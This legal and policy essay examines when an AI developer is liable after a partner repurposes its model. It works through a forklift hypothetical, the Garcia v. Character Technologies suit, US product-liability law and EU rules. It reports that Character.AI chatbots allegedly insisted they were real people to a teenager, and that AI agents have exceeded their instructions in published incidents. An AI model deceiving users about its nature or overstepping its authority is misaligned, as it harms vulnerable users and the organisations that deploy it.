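The forklift case would probably fail the first condition, because the model drafted schedules without any forklifts and so did not require them. A model that a developer sells specifically to control machinery might meet that condition, because it would be useless until someone connected a machine. The second condition would then depend largely on the developer's own test results. On the third condition, warehouse workers know that forklifts are dangerous, but they would not know that this one loses track of people when the floor gets busy.

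The equipment makers had sold the main product, whereas an AI developer often supplies only a part. The Court observed that a parts maker may know only that its part could be used in many products, some of them dangerous. But it said in a footnote that parts makers may sometimes have a duty to warn too.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, argued that the company that makes the dangerous part can prevent harm most cheaply, and that it has less reason to do so if others share its duty. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. He also objected that makers of safe products would have to spend money learning about other companies' dangerous ones. That objection is weaker when an AI developer already knows about the danger from its own tests.

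### The claim against Google

Character.AI's app lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of intense, sometimes sexual conversations with the chatbots. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and could not understand that the character he loved was not real. She blamed the app's design, including chatbots that insisted they were real people and the lack of age checks.

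Google did not run the app. The complaint tied it to Character.AI through a series of events:

- The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words.
- The founders left that November to start Character.AI. Garcia alleged that Google staff had invented and first built the model underlying its app.
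- In May 2023 Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing, including specialised chips, in return for a note that it could convert into shares.
- In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's technology, and rehired the founders. This was about five months after Sewell's death, so it could not have contributed to it.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Google asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the claims. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway allowed the component claim to go ahead. She wrote that Google would not have supplied a part if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual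 property and AI technology to the app, and that the app's developers had built it on Google's architecture.

Conway found that the cloud deal was enough to support the claim that Google had substantially participated in the integration. According to the complaint, the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words. Google's employees had worried about a similar problem.

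In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson said that the companies were entirely separate, and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling historic because it meant that Google could be liable for supplying the app's underlying technology.

The ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove this. Nobody had yet shown that any of Google's technology was in the app. The reasoning about the cloud deal also looks open to challenge. Renting out computers, however essential, is different from helping to decide how a model should fit into an app, and the Restatement says that technical services alone are not enough. Conway herself cited a case in which the court found no substantial participation even though a company had designed car seats with the carmaker.

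In a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman suggested that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for harm from products that others build on its model. Developers might then stop letting other companies build on their models. His suggestion goes further than the ruling, which relied on an unusually close relationship between Google and Character.AI. But Goldman has reason to worry about how Conway described the defect. Nearly every chatbot model writes in a human-like way, and if that makes the model itself defective, a supplier could be liable even if it never helped integrate the model.

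Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product at all. McWaters and Stubblefield explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026) that courts have long treated software as a service. Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design, but not so far as they arose from the ideas expressed in the chats. Goldman considers this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the chatbots said. The distinction would be easier to apply to the forklifts, because the delivery driver would be complaining about a forklift that turned the wrong way.

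### What the settlement and bankruptcy left undecided

No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal before the case was over, and a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that they had agreed to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Google, Character.AI and both founders, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

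As a result, no jury considered whether the model came from Google, whether it was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Lawyers can cite Conway's ruling in other cases, but it does not bind other judges. Newer lawsuits may not settle what a supplier owes either. In February 2026 a California court grouped several under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but these mainly concern a chatbot that its developer offers directly to the public.

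Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributed the bankruptcy to high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators. The company had more than $50 million in debt, and Disney opened the bidding for its assets at $20 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Anyone who now won damages against Character.AI would probably have to share what was left with its other creditors.

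Vitek had gone bankrupt, and so had the companies that made the Navy's asbestos. When the company most directly responsible cannot pay, injured people seek compensation from its suppliers. Gorsuch suspected that this had influenced the majority in the asbestos case, and he objected that the law should match liability to responsibility instead of making everyone pay for everyone else's mistakes. He was right that having money does not make a company responsible. But a developer can foresee that a small partner could not compensate the people its product might injure, and could require that partner to carry insurance before letting the model control machinery. Insurance would also protect the developer, because a partner's promise to cover the developer's legal costs, like the one in OpenAI's standard agreement, is worth little once the partner is bankrupt.

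### Whether the law rewards not looking

A developer might try to limit its liability by knowing as little as possible about its partners. Whether this would work depends on the legal claim, because each requires a different level of knowledge.

| Claim | What the supplier must have known | What else the injured person must show |
|---|---|---|
| Defective part, under section 5 | Nothing | The part's own defect caused the harm |
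| Substantial participation, under section 5 | Nothing | The supplier helped integrate the part, which made the product defective and caused the harm |
| Failure to warn, under the Supreme Court's maritime test | The danger, or facts that gave it reason to know of the danger | The product required the added part, and the supplier had no reason to think users would realise the danger |
| Negligence in Florida | Enough to foresee a risk to others | The supplier could control the risk, and its lack of reasonable care caused the harm |
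| Aiding and abetting | The partner's actual wrongdoing | The supplier gave substantial help |

Section 5 discourages developers from helping partners more than it discourages them from monitoring. A developer does not become a designer of a partner's product by reading the partner's traffic or knowing its plans. The Supreme Court of Tennessee discussed an earlier case in which a furnace maker knew how its customer would install the furnace. A worker fell into an open pit left by the installation, but the judge in that case overturned a jury verdict against the furnace maker because the customer had created the danger.

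But if the developer helps the warehouse partner rewrite its software so that the model steers fewer forklifts at once, it may have participated substantially in the design. It could then face a claim that it would have avoided by refusing to help. The rule limits this risk by requiring that the integration cause both the defect and the harm, so help that makes the forklifts safer should not lead to liability. However, the developer might have to go to trial to prove that its help made them safer.

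Liability for aiding and abetting gives developers the clearest reason not to monitor their partners, because it requires actual knowledge. Garcia also brought this claim against Google, and Conway let it proceed. She explained that ignoring warning signs does not amount to actual knowledge, citing cases about banks whose customers had committed fraud. In one, a court held that disregarding suspicious activity on an account was not enough. But in a case over a Ponzi scheme, an appeals court found that Wells Fargo could plausibly have known about the fraud, partly because its own investigator had examined the accounts and noticed unusual activity.

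Garcia used Google's safety research in the same way. Conway accepted that internal reports about LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. An AI company's lawyers could conclude that its researchers should write less down, which would make people less safe.

The claim also requires the supplier to give substantial help, and routine services open to everyone generally do not count. Conway contrasted the services Google had tailored to Character.AI with Twitter's, which terrorists had used like any other member of the public. A developer whose API is open to any business may be closer to Twitter than to Google. Goldman pointed out that Conway could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done about the employees' concerns since 2021. Evidence that they had dealt with the problem might have defeated the claim.

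The duty to warn applies to a supplier that has "reason to know" of a danger, which makes ignorance a weaker defense. A developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody had read the complaint in its inbox about a runaway forklift. But in tort law, a supplier usually has reason to know only if it already holds information from which a sensible person would infer the danger. The standard does not by itself oblige anyone to investigate, so a developer that stores no traffic and asks no questions may have no reason to know.

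Negligence law fills part of this gap because it requires companies to act as a reasonable company would, which can include checking. In Florida, a company that creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has to reduce the risk or see that others take sufficient precautions. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to establish such a duty, though she discussed the defendants together and did not explain how much control Google had. On this approach, a developer that runs the model on its own servers could be negligent because it never checked. The Eighth Circuit, by contrast, held that the supplier of a sound part had no duty to warn patients in negligence either. If duties depend on control, a developer could also try to escape them by handing over the model in a form that it cannot monitor or switch off.

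The DuPont case suggests that monitoring is much less risky for a supplier that acts on what it finds. The trial court's second reason for ruling in DuPont's favour was that, even if DuPont had owed the patients a warning, it had done enough by making sure that Vitek, an expert buyer, understood the risks. The appeals court did not need to consider this reason. A developer that discovers the forklifts, tells the partner in writing about the model's weakness and suspends access if nothing changes would have a similar defence. A developer is most at risk if it discovers the forklifts and keeps giving the partner special help without raising the problem.

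Still, a company deciding whether to start monitoring does not know what it will find. If its classifiers flag thousands of requests a day, it will fail to follow up on some that matter, and a lawyer may later present those flags as proof that the company knew of the danger. Courts could make this risk less of a deterrent to monitoring by refusing to treat an unreviewed flag as actual knowledge, while still holding a developer responsible if its staff confirmed a danger and did nothing.

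## The EU's Product Liability Directive and AI Act: who answers for a repurposed model

In the United States, several kinds of claim depend on what a supplier knew about its partner. EU product liability law depends much less on knowledge, so a developer gains less there by avoiding finding out what its partner is doing. The Product Liability Directive determines who compensates people injured by a defective product, while the AI Act determines who has to make a risky AI system safe. The two laws use different tests, so a developer could pass its AI Act duties to the warehouse partner and still have to compensate the delivery driver hit by the forklift.

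### When the new liability rules begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that a company first supplies or puts to use in the EU after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, but a correction in May changed it.) The old law still governs earlier products. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under that law. If the developer released its model in mid-2026 and the partner launched its forklift software in 2027, the two products could fall under different laws.

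The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries had to pass by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany then passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry had only a draft, and Januschewsky found no sign on 4 December that the government had sent a bill to parliament. In countries that miss the deadline, injured people will probably have to rely on the older rules for a while.

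EU countries generally may not adopt stricter or looser rules than the Directive's, but it leaves them some choices. For example, the Directive lets manufacturers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland will not allow this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

### A model as a product and as a component

Software now counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so a model that a partner reaches through an API qualifies. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explains this in its recitals, the notes that precede the articles, and adds that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information does not count as a product, which may leave room for argument about a chatbot whose bad advice someone follows, but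 hardly about software that steers a forklift.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. A company that gives away a model's weights may not be exempt, since it may still be acting commercially.

The model is also a component of the forklift system. The Directive defines "component" broadly enough to include a digital service that a product needs to work. The legislators' examples include live traffic data for a navigation system and a voice assistant that controls other devices. A model that runs on the developer's servers and chooses a forklift's route is very similar to these.

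The maker of a component is liable if the component is defective, it makes the finished product defective, and that product's manufacturer included it or agreed to its inclusion. The driver would not have to prove that the developer was careless or, as one branch of the US rule requires, that it helped the partner integrate the model. If both companies are liable, the driver can claim full compensation from either, and the companies then divide the amount between themselves. This would protect the driver if the partner went bankrupt.

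A contract cannot reduce the driver's compensation. A partner's promise to cover the developer's costs affects only how the two companies divide those costs.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it, including some kinds of misuse, and which other products they are likely to connect to it. Warnings help a manufacturer less than DuPont's letters might have helped DuPont in the United States, because the European Parliament and Council state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

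The Directive covers only some losses. The driver could claim for the injury and for a broken private phone, but the warehouse could not claim for crushed pallets. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability under the Directive either.

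The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in October 2026 about the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

### Control after the sale

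A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence suits a kettle better than a model that its developer keeps updating. The Directive therefore removes it when the defect comes from one of the following and the source is within the "manufacturer's control":

- software, including an update
- the lack of an update needed for safety
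- a digital service that the product depends on
- a substantial modification.

A manufacturer has control if it makes a change or adds a component itself, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates.

Suppose the model tracks the forklifts correctly in January. In March the developer installs a new version on its servers that sometimes confuses aisle six with aisle seven, and in April a truck turns into the wrong one. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that the January version was not defective. If an unrepaired security hole had been the fault instead, the developer could be liable for failing to repair it, even though the Directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates.

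How long this responsibility lasts therefore depends on how the developer supplies the model. A developer that provides it over an API controls every version for as long as it runs the service. If the model runs on a customer's closed network, the developer may be able to offer a safer version, but the legislators did not intend manufacturers to be liable when the customer fails to install it. A developer that publishes its weights can release an improved version but cannot install it on anyone's machines. It remains liable for defects that existed when it published the weights, unless the open-source exemption applies.

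As under US negligence law, a developer could reduce its liability by giving up control of its system. The incentive to do so is weaker in the EU, because the developer remains liable for defects present when it released the system.

### When a partner's changes make it the manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it to use, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

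1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

Turning a scheduling tool into a forklift controller seems to meet both conditions, because the hazard is now a moving forklift and the developer assessed the model only for drafting schedules. A developer that had advertised the model for controlling machines would find it harder to argue that it had not foreseen this use.

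The partner is liable for its own forklift software in any case, because it developed and sells it. The rule on modification matters more for the forklifts. If the partner rebuilt the forklifts' controls without the forklift maker's consent, the partner may count as the manufacturer of the modified forklifts. If the forklift maker approved the connection, the change was within the maker's control, and the maker could also be liable if the forklifts became defective as a result.

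The rule on consent gives AI developers a reason to avoid discussing partners' plans. A developer that vets the forklift plan and approves it in writing may bring the modification within its own control. If so, it can no longer argue that the defect came later, and it may share responsibility for the modified product. A developer that hears about the plan and says nothing is probably safer because, according to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. As with the US rule on helping to integrate a part, a developer's lawyers might advise it not to discuss the plan at all. But the risk comes from approving the plan, so the developer can still ask about it, object to it or refuse it.

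### The forklift accident under the Directive

Who must compensate the delivery driver depends on why the forklift turned into the loading bay. The table applies if the new rules cover both the model and the forklift software.

| What went wrong | Partner | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model mixed up locations because of a weakness it had from the start | Liable | Probably liable, unless it proves that the partner's design was to blame |
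| The developer's update caused the mix-up | Liable | Probably liable, and cannot argue that the defect arose later |
| The partner's own retraining caused the mix-up | Liable | Probably not liable, unless it authorised the retraining |
| The partner's software sent the model out-of-date truck positions | Liable | Not liable |

The first row, on the model's known trouble with more than a dozen moving objects, is the hardest. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is "attributable to the design of that product" or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. The developer would argue that its model was safe for drafting schedules, and that the danger came from letting it steer trucks with no separate system to check their positions.

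The driver could reply that companies now routinely connect models to tools, so the developer should have expected someone to try this. The Directive does not specify what happens when a weak component and a poor design both contribute. Since the developer has to prove the defence, it would probably lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. Its case would also be weaker if it had never told the partner about the dozen moving objects, because the partner could hardly have designed around a weakness it did not know about.

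If the trucks kept moving when they lost their connection to the model, the driver would have a stronger claim against the partner. The European Parliament and Council note that a product may be defective if it relies on the internet and does not stay safe when the connection fails.

The defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A developer that avoided counting how many objects its model could track would still be liable if an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. The EU rule removes much of the advantage that developers gain from ignorance under US aiding-and-abetting liability.

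The driver would normally have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is hard for someone who has never seen the software. Under the Directive, once the driver has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If they fail to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, the driver only has to show that the defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court will presume it. The companies can try to rebut these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumptions for difficult cases easier to obtain.

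A company can disclose only the evidence it has. A developer with a zero data retention agreement might have no record of the command that sent the forklift into the loading bay, and failing to produce one would probably not break the disclosure rule. But the missing record could strengthen the driver's argument that proof was excessively difficult. The legislators also say that courts should presume a defect if a product lacks logging that safety law requires.

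### How the AI Act makes a partner the provider

The AI Act applies directly in every member state and places most of its duties on an AI system's provider, roughly the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. According to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

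- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these directly covers repurposing. It requires no retraining, so a partner could become a provider by changing a prompt or connecting a tool.

The first provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it has to cooperate with the new provider. Since July 2026, Article 25 has listed this cooperation as including, where relevant, supplying technical documents good enough to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. If this duty applied in the warehouse example, the developer would have to disclose the weakness with a dozen moving objects. The duty does not apply if the first provider has "clearly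 specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

The Act distinguishes between a model and a system built on it. If the developer sold a ready-made AI assistant and the partner turned it into a forklift controller, the partner would become the provider by changing the assistant's purpose. If the developer supplied only a model, the partner would already be the provider because it built the system. A different part of Article 25 then applies, which requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This part has no exemption for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use, but it is unclear whether a partner that had broken its contract could demand such an agreement.

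*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often more complicated than the Act's categories. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain and on substantial modification.

It is also uncertain whether the forklift system would be high-risk under these rules. The Act covers a list of sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, and AI safety components in products that certain other EU laws regulate. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that the Commission's draft defines "safety component" under the Act independently of other product laws. A model that decides where a forklift drives among people could plausibly qualify. The draft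 also covers AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so the partner probably could not avoid the rules by dividing the steering among several agents.

But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, also amended the EU's Machinery Regulation. Which rules apply to the forklift depends on how each amended law covers AI in machinery. If only the machinery rules apply, the partner will have to meet their safety requirements, but the developer may have no duty under Article 25 to help.

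Even if Article 25 does apply, the high-risk rules take effect only on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives these postponed dates, which the final Omnibus kept. A forklift accident in 2027 could therefore lead to a claim under the Product Liability Directive before anyone had high-risk duties for the system that caused it.

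The AI Act does not cover systems that companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European version of the Claude Gov arrangement would therefore create no duties under Article 25, however dangerous the use. The exclusion ends if someone uses the same system for civilian purposes. The Product Liability Directive has no equivalent exclusion for military products.

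### What developers owe partners as makers of models

Whether or not the use is high-risk, the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documents must cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, how to integrate it, and its training data. The developer must provide them without waiting for a request and keep them up to date.

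These duties began on 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026. Developers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the duty to inform partners unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

A developer of a systemic-risk model must also assess and reduce risks across the EU, including risks from how people use the model, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Because these duties concern large-scale harm, they might require the developer to investigate if many partners were connecting its model to vehicles, but probably not to inspect one warehouse.

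The developer keeps these duties when a partner builds a system on its model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes an exception for developers that explicitly exclude the EU market. Banning high-risk uses would not be enough to meet that condition. The developer would still have to tell the warehouse partner about the model's limitations, though probably only in general terms. It might satisfy the rule by stating that the model is unreliable at tracking many moving objects, without revealing the test results.

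### When fine-tuning makes a partner the provider of a model

A partner that changes the model itself could also become a model provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

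Suppose the developer trained its model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is then:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

A warehouse partner that fine-tuned the model on its dispatch records might use 10²² operations, or 0.02% of the compute used in the original training. It would need about 1,700 times as much to reach the threshold.

If the partner doesn't know how much computing power the developer used and can't estimate it, it should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. This model is a systemic-risk model, so the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is still more than 300 times the computing power used in the partner's fine-tuning.

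A partner that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to downstream companies. When the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result remains the same model under the Act. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

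The threshold spares thousands of small companies from documenting models they did not train. But it is a poor measure of danger, because the warehouse partner could weaken the model's safeguards with fine-tuning that stays far below the limit. The partner could also connect an unmodified model to the forklifts, which uses no training compute. Partners therefore need to check the new purpose against Article 25 separately, even if they have changed the model little or not at all.

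### Whether a contract ban should end the duty to help

A developer that writes "not for high-risk use" in its contract may avoid the duty to cooperate under Article 25. The exemption depends on what the developer specified, and the text does not require the developer to look for breaches or act on them. Read literally, the exemption would still apply to a developer that knew about the forklifts and kept collecting its fees.

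There are good reasons for some exemption. Without one, any partner could ignore its contract and then demand documents and test access for a use the developer had refused to support. A small developer might be unable to afford that work. The ban also lets an honest partner know it should look for another supplier before it builds anything. A developer that helped with a forbidden use might also seem to have approved it, which could increase its risk of liability under the Product Liability Directive.

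But adding the sentence takes almost no effort, so every developer has a reason to include it, even if it expects partners to ignore the ban. The exemption would then remove the duty from the companies that know most about their models' weaknesses, and the delivery driver would gain nothing from a ban that nobody enforces.

Courts could decide some of these cases by how they interpret the words "clearly specified". If the contract forbids high-risk use but the developer's sales staff advertise the model for driverless vehicles, or its engineers help connect the forklifts, the developer has sent contradictory messages. A policy that allows high-stakes uses under conditions is probably not a clear ban either. OpenAI's rule on human review and Anthropic's safety rules for machines both imply that a partner may proceed if it meets the conditions.

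That wording is harder to apply to a developer that learns about the forklifts and does nothing, because its silence does not contradict its contract. The law should still withdraw the exemption if the developer fails to act within a reasonable time after its staff confirm the breach. It could act by telling the partner to stop and, if necessary, suspending access, and it should then not have to help the partner certify the forbidden system. If it keeps supplying the model, it should have to cooperate like any other first provider.

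Such a rule could make developers less willing to investigate, because they would lose the exemption only if they found something. Treating warnings separately from other assistance could reduce this problem. Preparing technical documents and arranging test access can be expensive and may expose trade secrets, so a contract ban could reasonably excuse a developer from both. Passing on a known failure mode usually takes one email. If the ban never excused a developer from sending such warnings, the forklift partner would learn about the dozen moving objects whether or not the developer had discovered its plans.

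The ban protects the developer much less when the driver claims compensation. It may help show that the developer intended the model only for scheduling, but a court must also consider foreseeable uses, and a use the developer has already seen is hard to call unforeseeable. Under the current wording, a developer could therefore lawfully withhold its test results from the partner under Article 25 and later have to pay for an injury those results might have prevented.

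## Arguments over how far the developer's duty should reach

Existing law does not settle how much a developer should do once a partner repurposes its system. Lawyers and policy researchers take three broad positions on what the rules should be. The first leaves responsibility with the partner that chose the new use. The second divides duties according to what each company knows and controls. The third gives the developer a duty that lasts as long as it supplies the model, because the developer deals with many partners and can change the model for all of them. Most writers draw on more than one position.

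### Responsibility for the partner that chose the use

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, come closest to the first position. They want regulators to focus on what people use AI for and what happens as a result. The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract or screen job applicants, and these uses share little except technical properties such as the model's size. Rules aimed at the model therefore cover many uses but barely address any particular danger. For example, testing the warehouse model on its own would reveal nothing about the footpath across aisle seven.

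Opponents of a broad duty point out that developers cannot foresee many uses of a general-purpose model, and that the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could not foresee. Telephone makers are not liable for crimes organised by phone, nor computer makers for harm planned on laptops.

The comparison with a telephone maker works when someone uses a sound product to do something wrong, but less well when the model itself sends a forklift the wrong way. A telephone maker takes no part in its customers' calls, whereas a developer that supplies a model over an API produces every answer. Once a partner has told the developer about the forklifts, the developer no longer needs to foresee that use. The comparison is therefore a stronger reason to limit what a developer must predict than to excuse it from acting on what it knows.

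A stronger reason to hold the partner responsible is that it decided to let the software act. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system to mark thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for how it uses the results.

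In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI agents. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a company that deploys one ought to expect this kind of harm, even if it cannot predict the details. They conclude that a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. The warehouse partner would at least have to confine each forklift to a permitted area and give someone a way to stop them all.

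Neither group frees developers of all responsibility. Wang and colleagues stress that developers keep control of the systems they release and have immense market power because there are so few of them. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether companies that deploy agents should be strictly liable, but warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents if they could not practically manage or insure the risk.

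### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues make the main case for sharing responsibility. They would allocate it according to how much each company contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. A company that uses the AI in a regulated activity, such as banking, would still be primarily responsible.

British financial regulation shows how this could work. The Financial Conduct Authority requires the firms it regulates to have IT outsourcing contracts that oblige the supplier to disclose developments that could seriously affect its service, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. Since 2025 the Treasury has also been able to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves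 every year, test how they would cope with various scenarios and rehearse their response to incidents.

A bank can insist on such terms because its regulator requires them, but the warehouse partner has no such requirement to cite. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making promises about agents whose actions are so hard to predict. Microsoft funded their research and, as an AI supplier, might well prefer a rule that leaves its customers primarily responsible. But Reed and colleagues also recommend extending regulation further to suppliers, which Microsoft would have less reason to welcome.

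Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, turn the principle into a test that a company can apply to itself. A company should take on a safety task if any of the following is true:

- It has enough information or capability to do something constructive.
- It has the opportunity to develop that capability.
- It has substantially more information or capability than others in the supply chain.

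Under this test, the developer would measure how many moving objects its model can track, and the partner would check the routes against the floor plan and fit emergency stops. The test is voluntary guidance, written mainly for developers of the largest models. Its weakness is that when two companies both qualify for a task, each may leave it to the other. A contract that assigns each task would solve this.

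Gardhouse and colleagues call the wider difficulty a "many-hands problem". They warn that making a company responsible achieves little if the company lacks timely information or the technical means to monitor and override an agent. Some companies, such as those that make the tools agents use, also fall outside the EU AI Act's main categories. In the warehouse, that could include the supplier of the truck-tracking software.

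Control also depends on who runs the model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which draws on the non-profit's April 2024 workshop with GitHub, points out that a company hosting someone else's model may be able to monitor its use much as an application's maker can. If the warehouse partner downloaded the model and ran it with a hosting company, the host would be better placed than the developer to notice the change from nightly schedules to constant steering.

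### A continuing duty for the developer

In *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* (2024), the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argued that developers were neglecting their partners' products. Developers' own chatbots had content filters that users could not turn off, but developers required few safety features from businesses that used the API. Yet those businesses were likely to account for most of the use and profit. The think tank wanted developers to enforce their policies on partners and publish how they did it, require partners to moderate content, build better tools for managing access, and let users and partners report problems.

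Developers have since tightened their policies and monitoring, but OpenAI and Anthropic still only reserve the right to act on violations, whereas a continuing duty would oblige them to act.

The best argument for such a duty is that a developer can learn from all its partners at once. Suppose 40 companies connect the same model to moving machines, and each has one near miss a year in which the model confuses two locations. Each company might dismiss its own as a fluke, but a developer that received all 40 reports would see a pattern and could correct the model for everyone. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that some risks are easier to reduce in the model than by having every agent builder add overlapping safeguards.

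The developer can correct the model only if reports of problems reach it, and a correction that helps one partner may harm another. An update that makes the model pause when locations are unclear might suit forklifts but delay ambulances. A continuing duty should therefore include telling partners before changes take effect, so they can test their own systems.

A duty to intervene would also give developers more opportunities to cut off competitors using safety as a pretext, and more say over their customers' lawful activities. The Center for American Progress likewise rejected any system that holds only one party accountable, including one that places all the responsibility on developers.

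A court may soon clarify how much care developers owe the public. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. But the case concerns OpenAI's own agents and models, so it may do little to clarify a developer's duty over a partner's forklifts.

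### Whether to regulate partners or developers

Williams and colleagues consider whom governments should regulate when one company modifies another's model. They define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model someone else built. Modifications include giving the model tools or building software that lets it act as an agent, so the definition covers the warehouse partner even if the partner never retrained the model.

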